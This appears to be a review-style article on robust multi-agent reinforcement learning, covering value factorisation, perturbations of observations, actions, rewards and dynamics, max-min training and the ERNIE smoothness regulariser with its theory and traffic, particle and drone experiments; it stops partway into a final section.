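# Regularisation and distributional methods for robust multi-agent reinforcement learning, and their cost to nominal performance

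## Agents that learn together, and what can disturb them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Typical applications are robot swarms, traffic lights, power grids and teams of units in video games. Training mostly happens in simulation, where the sensors work, the physics stays the same and every teammate does what it has learned to do. These conditions may not hold in deployment. Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of training methods that keep a team working when conditions differ from those in training. Such methods can reduce performance in ordinary conditions, and researchers disagree about how much.

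Disturbing one agent can make a whole team fail. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team to fight small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game used as a standard benchmark, and then altered only what one agent observed. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its reward from 20 to 9.4.

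### Policies, returns and games

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent knows. An agent that follows it receives rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return is their discounted sum, $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

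The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent with good estimates of $Q$ can act greedily by picking the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning, the classic way to learn these estimates, repeatedly moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$.

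With several agents, the model becomes a Markov game. All agents act at once, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Their interests may conflict. A Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) is the cooperative case, in which the agents share one reward and each sees only part of the state. At every step, agent $i$ receives an observation, adds it to its history $h^i$ of observations and actions, and draws an action from its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid h^i)$. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ give the probability that the environment then moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.

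Training such a team as one large agent is difficult because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) also found, in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, that this approach tends to produce a "lazy" agent. One agent learns something useful, and the other learns to do little because its exploration lowers the team's reward. If each agent instead learns independently, its environment keeps changing because its teammates are learning too.

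The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. The training algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, but once deployed, each agent acts only on its own history.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value factorisation is one way to carry out that compromise. The algorithm learns a team value $Q_{tot}$ and builds it from one function $Q_i$ per agent, so that each agent can choose its action by looking only at its own $Q_i$. For this to work, the individually greedy actions must together form the best joint action:

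$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a^1} Q_1(h^1, a^1), \dots, \arg\max_{a^N} Q_N(h^N, a^N)\right)$$

The literature calls this the individual-global-max condition, or IGM, a name that goes back to *QTRAN* (2019), which proposed a more general factorisation method.

The value decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues meets the condition by making $Q_{tot}$ the sum of the $Q_i$. Raising any term raises the sum, so $Q_{tot}$ is highest when each agent maximises its own $Q_i$. Agents do not need individual rewards, because training measures the error of the sum against the team's reward and backpropagates it to each agent's network.

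Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, noticed that a sum is more than the condition requires. It is enough that $Q_{tot}$ never falls when some $Q_i$ rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX combines the agents' individual values in a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value. Separate small networks compute those weights from the full state, which is available during training. This lets the joint value depend on the state in any way.

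A toy game shows the benefit of this extra freedom. One agent's first move selects one of two payoff tables. In the safe table, every joint action pays 7. In the other, both agents choosing A pays 0, a mismatch pays 1, and both choosing B pays 8. No sum of one function per agent can reproduce these four payoffs. When training samples the four cells equally often, the best additive fit assigns 6.5 to the cell that pays 8, which is less than the 7 available in the safe table. Agents trained with VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that cell, so they chose the safe table and earned 7, while agents trained with QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

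QMIX is limited too, because it cannot exactly represent tasks in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as when two people meet in a corridor and must step to opposite sides.

Both methods also train $Q_{tot}$ towards a target that takes the maximum over the next joint action, so its estimates assume that every agent will act greedily from the next step on. Lin and colleagues observe that such networks predict the team's reward poorly once an agent misbehaves. The monotonic structure gives some protection against a single mistake, because an agent's greedy choice remains the best one according to $Q_{tot}$, whatever a teammate does at that step. It gives no such protection against a teammate that keeps making mistakes, because the estimate assumes that later actions will be greedy.

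### Four kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a change to observations, actions, rewards or dynamics that was absent from ordinary training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) classifies the field by these four targets, because the target largely determines which mathematical model and training method fit.

Noisy sensors or an attacker can perturb an agent's observations, so that it picks an action suited to a situation it is not in. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested three grades of perturbation in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*: random noise, changes that an attacker computes from the agent's own network to do as much immediate harm as possible, and changes that the attacker learns by reinforcement learning. They applied each grade either lightly to all agents or more heavily to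 one.

When its actions are perturbed, an agent may observe correctly but execute a different action from the one it chose, for example because a motor jams or an intruder takes over the controls. The same experiments used a blend to model this, $\epsilon\hat\pi + (1-\epsilon)\pi$, in which the faulty policy $\hat\pi$ has weight $\epsilon$. Other work replaces the agent's policy altogether.

Perturbed rewards can do damage earlier, while the agents are still learning. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) corrupted 10% of the total reward while training StarCraft teams with QMIX and with MAPPO, a popular method that adjusts the policies directly. Neither method withstood the corruption, which tended to fall on the moments when an enemy takes damage or dies and the reward jumps. The agents learned to run away from the enemy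 together. Rewards can also be uncertain without an attacker. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* considers the case where an agent may not know the other agents' reward functions. The goal is an equilibrium that holds up despite this uncertainty, where an equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own.

When the dynamics are perturbed, the same joint action in the same state has a different outcome than it did in training. For example, a robot may be heavier than the simulated one, or a building may lose heat faster than the model predicted. Any policy moved from a simulator to a real machine faces this problem to some degree.

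Some authors count corrupted messages between agents as a further kind of disturbance, but a corrupted message is much like a corrupted observation to the agent that reads it. Distinguishing the kinds matters in practice because protection against one does not reliably carry over to another.

### How one fault reaches the rest of the team

Suppose agent 1's camera fails and a false observation leads it to take a wrong action. As part of the joint action, this pushes the environment into a state that the team rarely visited in training. At the next step, agent 2 observes this state accurately and adds it to its history. But agent 2 learned to interpret agent 1's movements when agent 1 was always competent, so it may follow agent 1 into an ambush. The other agents then add agent 2's odd move to their own histories. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*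 (2023) describes this chain from action to state to observation to history, and attributes part of the problem to training, because robots that have only practised with well-behaved partners come to rely on them too much.

Lin and colleagues built an attack that exploits this chain. They first froze the other agents and trained an adversary to find the victim's actions that would lower the team's long-run reward the most. Then they searched for a small change to the victim's observation that would make it choose such an action. Fooling the victim at random moments is much less effective, because many wrong actions barely reduce the team's reward. When the wrong actions were chosen this way, tampering with the observations hurt the team almost as much as controlling the victim's actions directly. A fault in one agent's observations can therefore affect the other agents as a fault in its actions.

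Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that small mismatches between the modelled and real dynamics can also spread among agents and cause coordination failures, because each agent sees only part of the state and shares its reward with the others.

### What robustness costs

Nominal performance is a trained policy's return in the unperturbed training environment. Robust performance is the same policy's return under a stated perturbation, in the worst case unless an average is specified. The nominal cost of robust training is the best achievable nominal performance minus the nominal performance of the robustly trained policy.

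Suppose one policy earns 10 in normal conditions, the most any policy can, and 2 after the environment shifts. Another earns 9 in normal conditions and 7 after the shift.

| Policy | Nominal performance | Robust performance | Nominal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Robust training | 9 | 7 | 1 |

The second policy's return is 1 lower than the first's in nominal conditions and 5 higher under the shift. It therefore has the higher return on average if the shift affects more than one deployment in six. If the shift is rarer than that, the first policy does better on average, although someone who runs a power grid might still prefer the second.

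Published robustness figures are hard to compare, partly because some are averages and others are worst cases. A policy that scores 9 under five kinds of shift and 0 under a sixth has an average of 7.5 and a worst case of 0, and either number can be reported as its robustness. Li, Mao and colleagues define robustness as an average over perturbations, but for changes to the environment they report the worst of 50 sampled runs.

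The drop in nominal performance is also hard to measure because nobody knows the best nominal performance achievable on a realistic task. Researchers instead use the score of an ordinarily trained baseline. If that baseline was poorly tuned, the measured drop is too small, or even negative.

The terms *distributional* and *distributionally robust* are easy to confuse. Distributional methods learn the whole probability distribution of future return, whereas ordinary methods learn only its mean. They usually do this in one fixed environment. Distributionally robust methods optimise for the worst probability distribution in an uncertainty set, the collection of environments or rewards to which a policy must be robust.

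### Max-min training, the older approach

The most direct way to prepare for trouble is to train against it. In max-min training the policy maximises return while an adversary minimises it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, brought this idea to deep multi-agent learning with an algorithm called M3DDPG. Each agent $i$ trains as though all the others had turned against it:

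$$\max_{\theta_i} \; \min_{a_{-i}} \; Q_i(\mathbf{o}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, $\mathbf{o}$ is the observations of all agents, and $a_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$. Solving the inner minimisation exactly is intractable for a neural network with continuous actions, so M3DDPG moves the other agents' actual actions one small gradient step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$. With a step size of zero, this is ordinary training. Larger steps should give more robustness but make learning harder.

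Li, Wu and colleagues tested the trained agents in four small games that mix cooperation and competition. They froze the agents and trained a new opponent whose only aim was to hurt them. The M3DDPG agents earned more than ordinarily trained ones in all four games. The researchers acknowledge that their single-step shortcut finds only the worst case nearby, and that an opponent with a drastically different strategy can still do damage.

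*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) addresses a weakness in how M3DDPG estimates the worst case. M3DDPG takes one gradient step, which lands on an action whose value is at or above the true minimum, so it trains against an overestimate of the worst-case value. ROMAX replaces each nonlinear unit of the value network with linear bounds. The relaxed problem contains every output that the real network could produce, so its minimum is at or below the true one, and a linear program finds it quickly. The training objective weights the ordinary value by $1-\kappa$ and this pessimistic one by $\kappa$, because the pessimistic bound can be very loose early in training.

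The word "certified" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The bound applies to the learned value estimate, within a small ball around the other agents' current actions, and does not guarantee the return in the real environment. When $\kappa$ is below 1, the mixed objective is also no longer a lower bound on the worst case.

Treating every teammate as an adversary is also pessimistic. For example, a robot that expects its partner to drop a table has little reason to lift its own end. M3DDPG reduces this pessimism by using smaller perturbations for collaborators than for competitors. However, Li, Mao and colleagues point out that training against slight misbehaviour by all the other agents does not prepare an agent for severe misbehaviour by one of them.

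*Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries* (Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers, 2021) presents ROM-Q, which instead assumes that an attacker controls exactly $K$ of the $N$ agents and chooses both the victims and their actions. At every learning step, the algorithm solves one linear program for each possible group of victims, $\binom{N}{K}$ in all, and trains on the worst result.

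The test of ROM-Q used a network of two computers that share incoming tasks. Each computer can hold three tasks, and an overflow carries a penalty of 100. Ordinary Q-learning let tasks pile up close to the limit, since processing them also carries a penalty, and its reward collapsed once attacks became frequent. ROM-Q processed tasks early and earned the most under every attack tested. Its nominal performance, meaning its reward without attacks, was slightly lower than Q-learning's because of the penalties for this precautionary processing.

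Two computers are an easy case. If any subset of $N$ agents may be compromised, there are $2^N$ cases, counting the one in which nobody is: 1,024 for ten agents and over a million for twenty. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* reduces this number by considering at most $k$ compromised agents, which leaves 56 cases when $k = 2$ and $N = 10$. Even so, an algorithm that divides its training time among many cases trains on each one only briefly. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, the simulated attackers then stay weak, and the defenders remain vulnerable to strong ones.

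Newer adversarial methods are more selective about when they disturb agents during training. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds two players to the game, an Adversary and a Switcher. The Switcher decides which agent malfunctions and when, and learns to save malfunctions for the states in which they hurt performance most. In other defences, each agent maintains a belief about which teammates are faulty.

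## Penalising policies that react sharply to small input changes

Max-min training needs an adversary that can estimate how much each disturbance would lower the team's return. A simpler defence, which needs no such estimate, trains each agent to act almost the same way when its observation changes slightly, so that a small sensor error cannot do much harm.

The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. A policy with a small constant is smooth. One way to get a smooth policy is to add a penalty, called a regulariser, to the training objective, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets its strength. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a regulariser of this kind for teams, in a method called ERNIE. A similar penalty already existed for single agents,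 but its purpose was to learn from fewer samples.

### The penalty and how training computes it

For an agent with observation $o$ and policy $\pi_\theta$, the penalty is

$$R(o;\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta),\, \pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation of the observation, $\epsilon$ is its maximum size, and $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For stochastic policies, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two action distributions. For deterministic policies and Q-functions, it is the ordinary distance between the two outputs. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the average penalty, summed over the agents.

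Each update goes as follows:

1. The algorithm computes its usual loss on a batch of observations.
2. For each observation it starts from some small $\delta$ and takes a few gradient steps that increase $D$. If $\delta$ grows larger than $\epsilon$, the algorithm pulls it back.
3. It evaluates the penalty at the final $\delta$.
4. It takes one gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss and the weighted penalty together.

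With the KL divergence, the search in step 2 cannot start from $\delta = 0$, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

ERNIE leaves the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged, so it can be added to Q-learning and to methods that adjust policies directly. It is also fairly fast. In a navigation task with three agents, 50 episodes took 1.13 seconds with MADDPG (a common algorithm for continuous actions), 1.83 seconds with MADDPG plus ERNIE, and 3.25 seconds with M3DDPG (the max-min method).

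The penalty does not distinguish changes in behaviour that would lose the game from those that would make no difference. Lin and colleagues found that many wrong actions barely reduce a team's reward, so some of the smoothing is wasted. Conversely, a shift in probabilities that is small as measured by $D$ can still greatly reduce the reward if it happens at a critical moment.

### Why the attack is part of the gradient

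Bukharin and colleagues found that the plain version of this training was often unstable. The ordinary gradient holds the perturbation $\delta$ fixed while it changes the policy parameters $\theta$. Suppose the worst perturbation currently pushes an observation to the left. The update flattens the policy on that side, the worst perturbation switches to the right, and the next update is computed against a different attack. In a team, this happens to every agent while its teammates' behaviour is also changing.

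Their remedy is to treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower. The follower's response is predictable because it comes from a known formula, repeated a fixed number of times $J$:

$$\delta^{j+1} = \delta^{j} + \eta\, \nabla_\delta D\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta^{j}),\, \pi_\theta(o)\big)$$

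with step size $\eta$. Every step depends on $\theta$, so the final perturbation $\delta^J$ does as well, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta^J}\,\frac{\partial \delta^J}{\partial \theta}$$

The ordinary gradient contains only the first term. The second term accounts for how the attack changes with the policy, which discourages updates that only move the vulnerability elsewhere. Approximating this term by finite differences takes two extra backward passes.

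The idea came from natural language processing, where *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021) differentiated through the attack in the same way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) had already applied a leader-follower game to robust reinforcement learning, in both single-agent and multi-agent tasks.

### Faulty teammates and very large teams

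Smoothness in an agent's own observation gives no direct protection against a teammate that does the wrong thing. For that case Bukharin and colleagues offer a variant, ERNIE-A, which smooths the team's joint Q-function with respect to actions:

$$R^A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}' \text{ differs from } \mathbf{a} \text{ in at most } K \text{ agents}} \big(Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - Q(s,\mathbf{a}')\big)^2$$

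Checking every group of $K$ agents would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm searches greedily. It finds the single change to one agent's action that alters $Q$ the most, fixes that change, and looks for the next one. This takes about $|\mathcal{A}| \cdot N \cdot K$ evaluations for $N$ agents with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions each. In the experiments, $K = 1$ was enough.

With $K=1$, ERNIE-A penalises the joint Q-function for changing when an agent picks a better or worse action. The function is useful because of these changes, and if $\lambda$ is too large, its values no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones.

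ERNIE has another variant for teams too large to model agent by agent. Mean-field methods replace the other agents with a summary, such as the distribution $d_s$ of states across the population. ERNIE perturbs this distribution and penalises the largest resulting change in the Q-values over all distributions $d_s'$ within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of $d_s$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the hard limit is difficult to enforce, the implementation subtracts a multiple of the distance from the quantity that the attacker maximises. Bukharin and colleagues call this variant distributionally robust. The uncertainty is in the distribution of the other agents' states, while the environment's dynamics stay fixed.

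### What the theorems guarantee

The theory starts from a smooth environment. Suppose that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, that moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most $L_r$, and that it changes the probabilities of the next state by at most $L_P$ in total. Then the Q-function of any policy is smooth too, with constant

$$L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

In such an environment there is a smooth policy that is nearly optimal. For any $\epsilon' > 0$, some policy $\pi$ satisfies

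$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \|\pi(\cdot|s) - \pi(\cdot|s')\|_1 \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|\, L_Q}{\epsilon'}\,\|s-s'\|$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value. The first inequality limits the nominal cost and the second limits the policy's Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$. A small $\epsilon'$ means little lost performance but a sharper policy. The proof constructs the policy by feeding the optimal Q-function into a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(\eta Q^*(s,a))$ with $\eta = \log|\mathcal{A}|/\epsilon'$. Where two actions are almost equally good, this policy mixes them, so its behaviour changes gradually from one to the other.

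The printed proof mistakenly bounds the total probability of clearly inferior actions by $\epsilon'$, when the chosen $\eta$ only guarantees a bound of 1. The theorem still holds, because a softmax loses at most $\log|\mathcal{A}|/\eta = \epsilon'$ in expected value per step. This argument also halves the stated bound on the loss, to $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$.

The link to robustness is a bound on the damage from observation noise. If noise shifts every observation by at most $\delta_{\max}$, then

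$$|V^\pi(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2 L_\pi \delta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the same policy acting on noisy observations. At each step the noise changes the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi\delta_{\max}$ in total. After $t$ steps, the probabilities of being in each state have therefore drifted by at most $t L_\pi\delta_{\max}$, and adding up the discounted effects gives the bound. It holds even in an environment that is not smooth, and even if an attacker chooses the noise.

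Summing the terms in the proof exactly gives half the published bound. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same halved constant for a version of the bound that averages the change in the policy over the states the policy visits. They also correct an older single-agent bound whose constant was slightly too small.

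None of these results covers a change in the dynamics. Bukharin and colleagues leave that case to future work, although most of their traffic experiments test it.

### A worked example

Combining the two bounds gives the guaranteed level of protection. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_r = L_P = 0.1$, there are five actions, and the noise is at most $\delta_{\max} = 0.001$. Then $L_Q = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1/0.1 = 1$.

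The smooth policy loses at most $2\epsilon'/0.1 = 20\epsilon'$ in nominal conditions. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $5\log 5/\epsilon' \approx 8.05/\epsilon'$, so the noise costs at most another $2 \times 8.05 \times 0.001/(0.01\,\epsilon') \approx 1.61/\epsilon'$. In total:

$$20\epsilon' + \frac{1.61}{\epsilon'}$$

This sum is smallest at $\epsilon' \approx 0.28$, where each part is about 5.7 and the total is about 11.3. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the best policy has a return of 10, the theorems guarantee only that the smooth policy will have a return of at least −1.3 under noise of one thousandth of a unit.

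Much of the looseness comes from the proofs. The smoothness bound contains a factor of $|\mathcal{A}|$ because its proof adds up the changes in the Q-values over all the actions. But the total change in a softmax's probabilities is never more than the largest change in any single input, so the factor is unnecessary and the bound becomes $\log|\mathcal{A}|\,L_Q/\epsilon'$. With this and the two halved constants, the total becomes $10\epsilon' + 0.16/\epsilon'$, which has a minimum of about 2.5.

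A longer horizon makes even the sharpened bound uninformative. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and everything else unchanged, $L_Q$ rises to 10 and the bound is about 254, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 200.

### From one agent to a team

Bukharin and colleagues say that their results "trivially carry over" to cooperative teams if $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions. The inequalities still hold, but the published smoothness bound grows with the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. The table continues the example, in which no loss can exceed 20, with five actions per agent and the same $L_Q$ and noise size.

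| Agents | Joint actions | Total bound as published | Total bound after sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 35.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 125 | 98.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 634 | 5.7 |

The published bound is already vacuous with two agents. In the sharpened version, $\log|\mathcal{A}|$ grows only linearly with the number of agents, so the published bound's exponential growth is a flaw of its proof rather than of smooth policies.

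The existence theorem does not show that a near-optimal smooth policy exists for a decentralised team, and sharper constants would not change this. The theorem's policy is a softmax over joint actions that depends on the full state, whereas deployed agents see only part of the state and choose separately. Suppose two robots carrying a table must both pass an obstacle on the left or both on the right, and the two routes are about equally good. The softmax over joint actions puts nearly half its probability on each route. If each robot instead draws its own action independently with the same individual probabilities, they pick opposite sides about half the time.

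A further theorem shows that if the target policy or Q-function is smooth enough, a sufficiently wide neural network can approximate it closely while having nearly the same Lipschitz constant. The required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is no guide to practical network sizes. But Bukharin and colleagues also found experimental support for wider networks. They tuned networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units to perform similarly under light perturbation, and under heavier perturbation those with 32 and 64 units fell well behind.

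### The traffic, particle and drone experiments

In the main experiments, four agents controlled simulated traffic lights at the junctions of a two-by-two grid, with one decision per second. The reward subtracted points for queues, waiting time, delays, emergency stops and light changes, and added points for cars that got through. The agents trained without perturbations for five episodes of 3,000 steps. Perturbations introduced after training changed the speed of the cars, the traffic flows or the road network, or added noise to the observations. The reported results generally cover five runs per algorithm.

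The experiments added ERNIE to the existing algorithms QCOMBO, a form of Q-learning, and COMA, which adjusts policies directly. Another baseline replaced the adversarial $\delta$ with Gaussian noise. It performed well under Gaussian sensor noise but poorly under changes such as a different car speed. The comparison is not quite even, because the baseline's noise came from a standard normal distribution instead of matching the radius $\epsilon$.

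Most of the results are in graphs, but the appendix has figures for COMA. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Unperturbed | Noise 0.1 | Noise 1.0 | Cars at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | −94.0 | −108.1 | −113.2 | −108.5 |
| COMA with ERNIE | −78.4 | −86.4 | −102.5 | −91.7 |
| COMA with ERNIE, no Stackelberg gradient | −83.1 | −84.7 | −101.4 | −91.7 |

ERNIE beats plain COMA in every column, including the unperturbed one, where it leads by about 16 points. Measured nominal performance was therefore higher with the penalty, so plain COMA must have been some way below its best after five episodes, and the penalty evidently helped COMA learn.

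That early lead accounts for most of ERNIE's advantage elsewhere. With faster cars, ERNIE lost 13 points and plain COMA lost 14. Under heavy noise, ERNIE lost 24 points and COMA only 19. ERNIE clearly lost less only under light noise, where it dropped 8 points against COMA's 14. For COMA at least, the table is better evidence that ERNIE improves training than that it improves robustness.

Another experiment fits this reading. The researchers trained each algorithm from ten random starting points and ranked the results in two perturbed traffic environments. The best runs were equally good for all the algorithms, but ERNIE had fewer bad runs.

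The evidence for the Stackelberg gradient is mixed. In the table, it improves the score by about 5 points in the unperturbed environment and makes no clear difference under perturbation. The study's text also reports a benefit under small amounts of noise, but the tabulated scores at noise 0.1 are slightly worse with the Stackelberg gradient. In the particle games, the version with the Stackelberg gradient did as well as or better than the version without it.

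The researchers also tested ERNIE on larger grids by copying the four trained agents across them. With QCOMBO, ERNIE greatly improved the reward, from −402 to −217 on a four-by-four grid and from −321 to −153 on a six-by-six grid. With COMA, full ERNIE did slightly worse than the baseline on both grids (−394 against −384 and −337 against −331), although the accompanying text describes an improvement. ERNIE without the Stackelberg gradient beat COMA on both grids.

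ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than the baselines when an adversary changed the action of one randomly chosen agent 3% or 5% of the time. In four particle games, in which simple agents navigate, chase or communicate, ERNIE matched or beat MADDPG at every noise level plotted. M3DDPG also gave some protection against noisy observations, although it trains only against hostile actions. ERNIE's mean-field variant did better than its baseline in navigation with 3 to 30 agents. Two simulated drones playing follow-the-leader were less sensitive to Gaussian noise with ERNIE than with the MAPPO baseline.

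Later studies have used ERNIE as a baseline in StarCraft, with weaker results. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it won 97.5% of battles on average in the mildest condition and 43.2% under the paper's own attack. That attack forces harmful actions on one agent after another, which ERNIE's penalty on reactions to observations was not designed to prevent. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained teams whose members periodically could not see or coordinate with part of the group. Across five seeds, these teams won more often than ERNIE's, both under attack and when allied units were missing. ERNIE is also a baseline for MIR3, which penalises how much actions depend on past observations, and in a study of how far tuning alone can improve robustness.

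### Tasks that need sharp reactions

In some tasks the best policy is not smooth. For example, swinging a pendulum upright with a weak motor requires pushing as hard as possible one way and then, at the right instant, just as hard the other way, so a tiny difference in angle or speed can reverse the best action.

Bukharin and colleagues reply that many environments are smooth almost everywhere and change abruptly only in a few states, such as when a lander touches the ground. They add that where the best policy does react sharply, it is usually fragile, so a smoother one may do better once conditions change. Both points are reasonable, but in making the second they concede some loss of nominal performance.

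*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) measured how much limiting a policy's sensitivity to its inputs reduces nominal performance on the pendulum. An unconstrained network scored −153, and a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 4 scored only slightly worse, at −157. The constrained network also kept the pendulum upright despite a delay of a tenth of a second or a small adversarial attack, while the unconstrained network failed under either one. Lowering the limit to 3 harmed performance.

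A single limit on how sharply a policy can react has to suit both the states that need a sharp reaction and those that do not. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) points out that such a limit can therefore rule out the optimal policy. ERNIE's penalty acts locally, around the observations that occur in training, but it uses the same $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ everywhere. Bukharin and colleagues suggest, as future work, adapting $\lambda$ to the state.

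*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of performance to restricting the policy in many directions of the state space at once, more than to smoothness itself. Its method, CATS, smooths behaviour over time and does not penalise reactions to nearby states. In nearly all the tests, the resulting policies were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods that do penalise such reactions. ERNIE restricts the policy in every direction within its radius, including ones in which the environment never moves. That may be unavoidable against an attacker, who can push an observation in any direction.

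Robust training can lower nominal performance even when no sharp reaction is needed. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study single agents under the assumption that no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. Ordinary training and max-min training then share the same optimal policy, so in principle robustness need not reduce nominal performance. Yet in four simulated robot tasks, max-min training lowered it by 32% to 72%. They attribute this to the strongest adversary, which creates many mediocre policies that no small change can improve, so gradient-based training gets stuck. Weakening the adversary during training recovered part of the lost performance.

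### Networks with a built-in limit

ERNIE encourages smoothness but does not measure $L_\pi$, so we cannot compute the noise bound for its policies. An alternative is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a chosen limit, regardless of training.

The classic technique is spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value so that no layer can amplify a change in its input. *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to the value network to make learning more stable. The technique is very restrictive for policies, because it limits the network's Lipschitz constant through the product of the layers' constants, which usually far overestimates the true value. Barbara and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with newer designs, including the Sandwich layer, which limits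 each layer together with its nonlinearity and so constrains the individual weight matrices less.

Each design was tested with four random starting points on the video game Pong, in which scores run from −21 to 21. The last column shows the smallest attack that made the policy lose.

| Network | Limit | Largest ratio found | Nominal score | Attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
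| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | never won |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

At a limit of 10, the network with spectral normalisation lost almost every point, while the Sandwich network's nominal score fell by 0.6 points and it withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the unconstrained network could. The apparent loss of performance from smoothness therefore depended heavily on how the network enforced it. These were single-agent games. In a team, a limit on each agent's network would make every policy smooth, but it would not help the agents coordinate their choices.

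### A recent multi-agent successor

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses a penalty very close to ERNIE's. Four robots that share one policy must reach their goals on an eight-by-eight grid without colliding, and each sees only the cells around it. The baseline is PPO, the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends.

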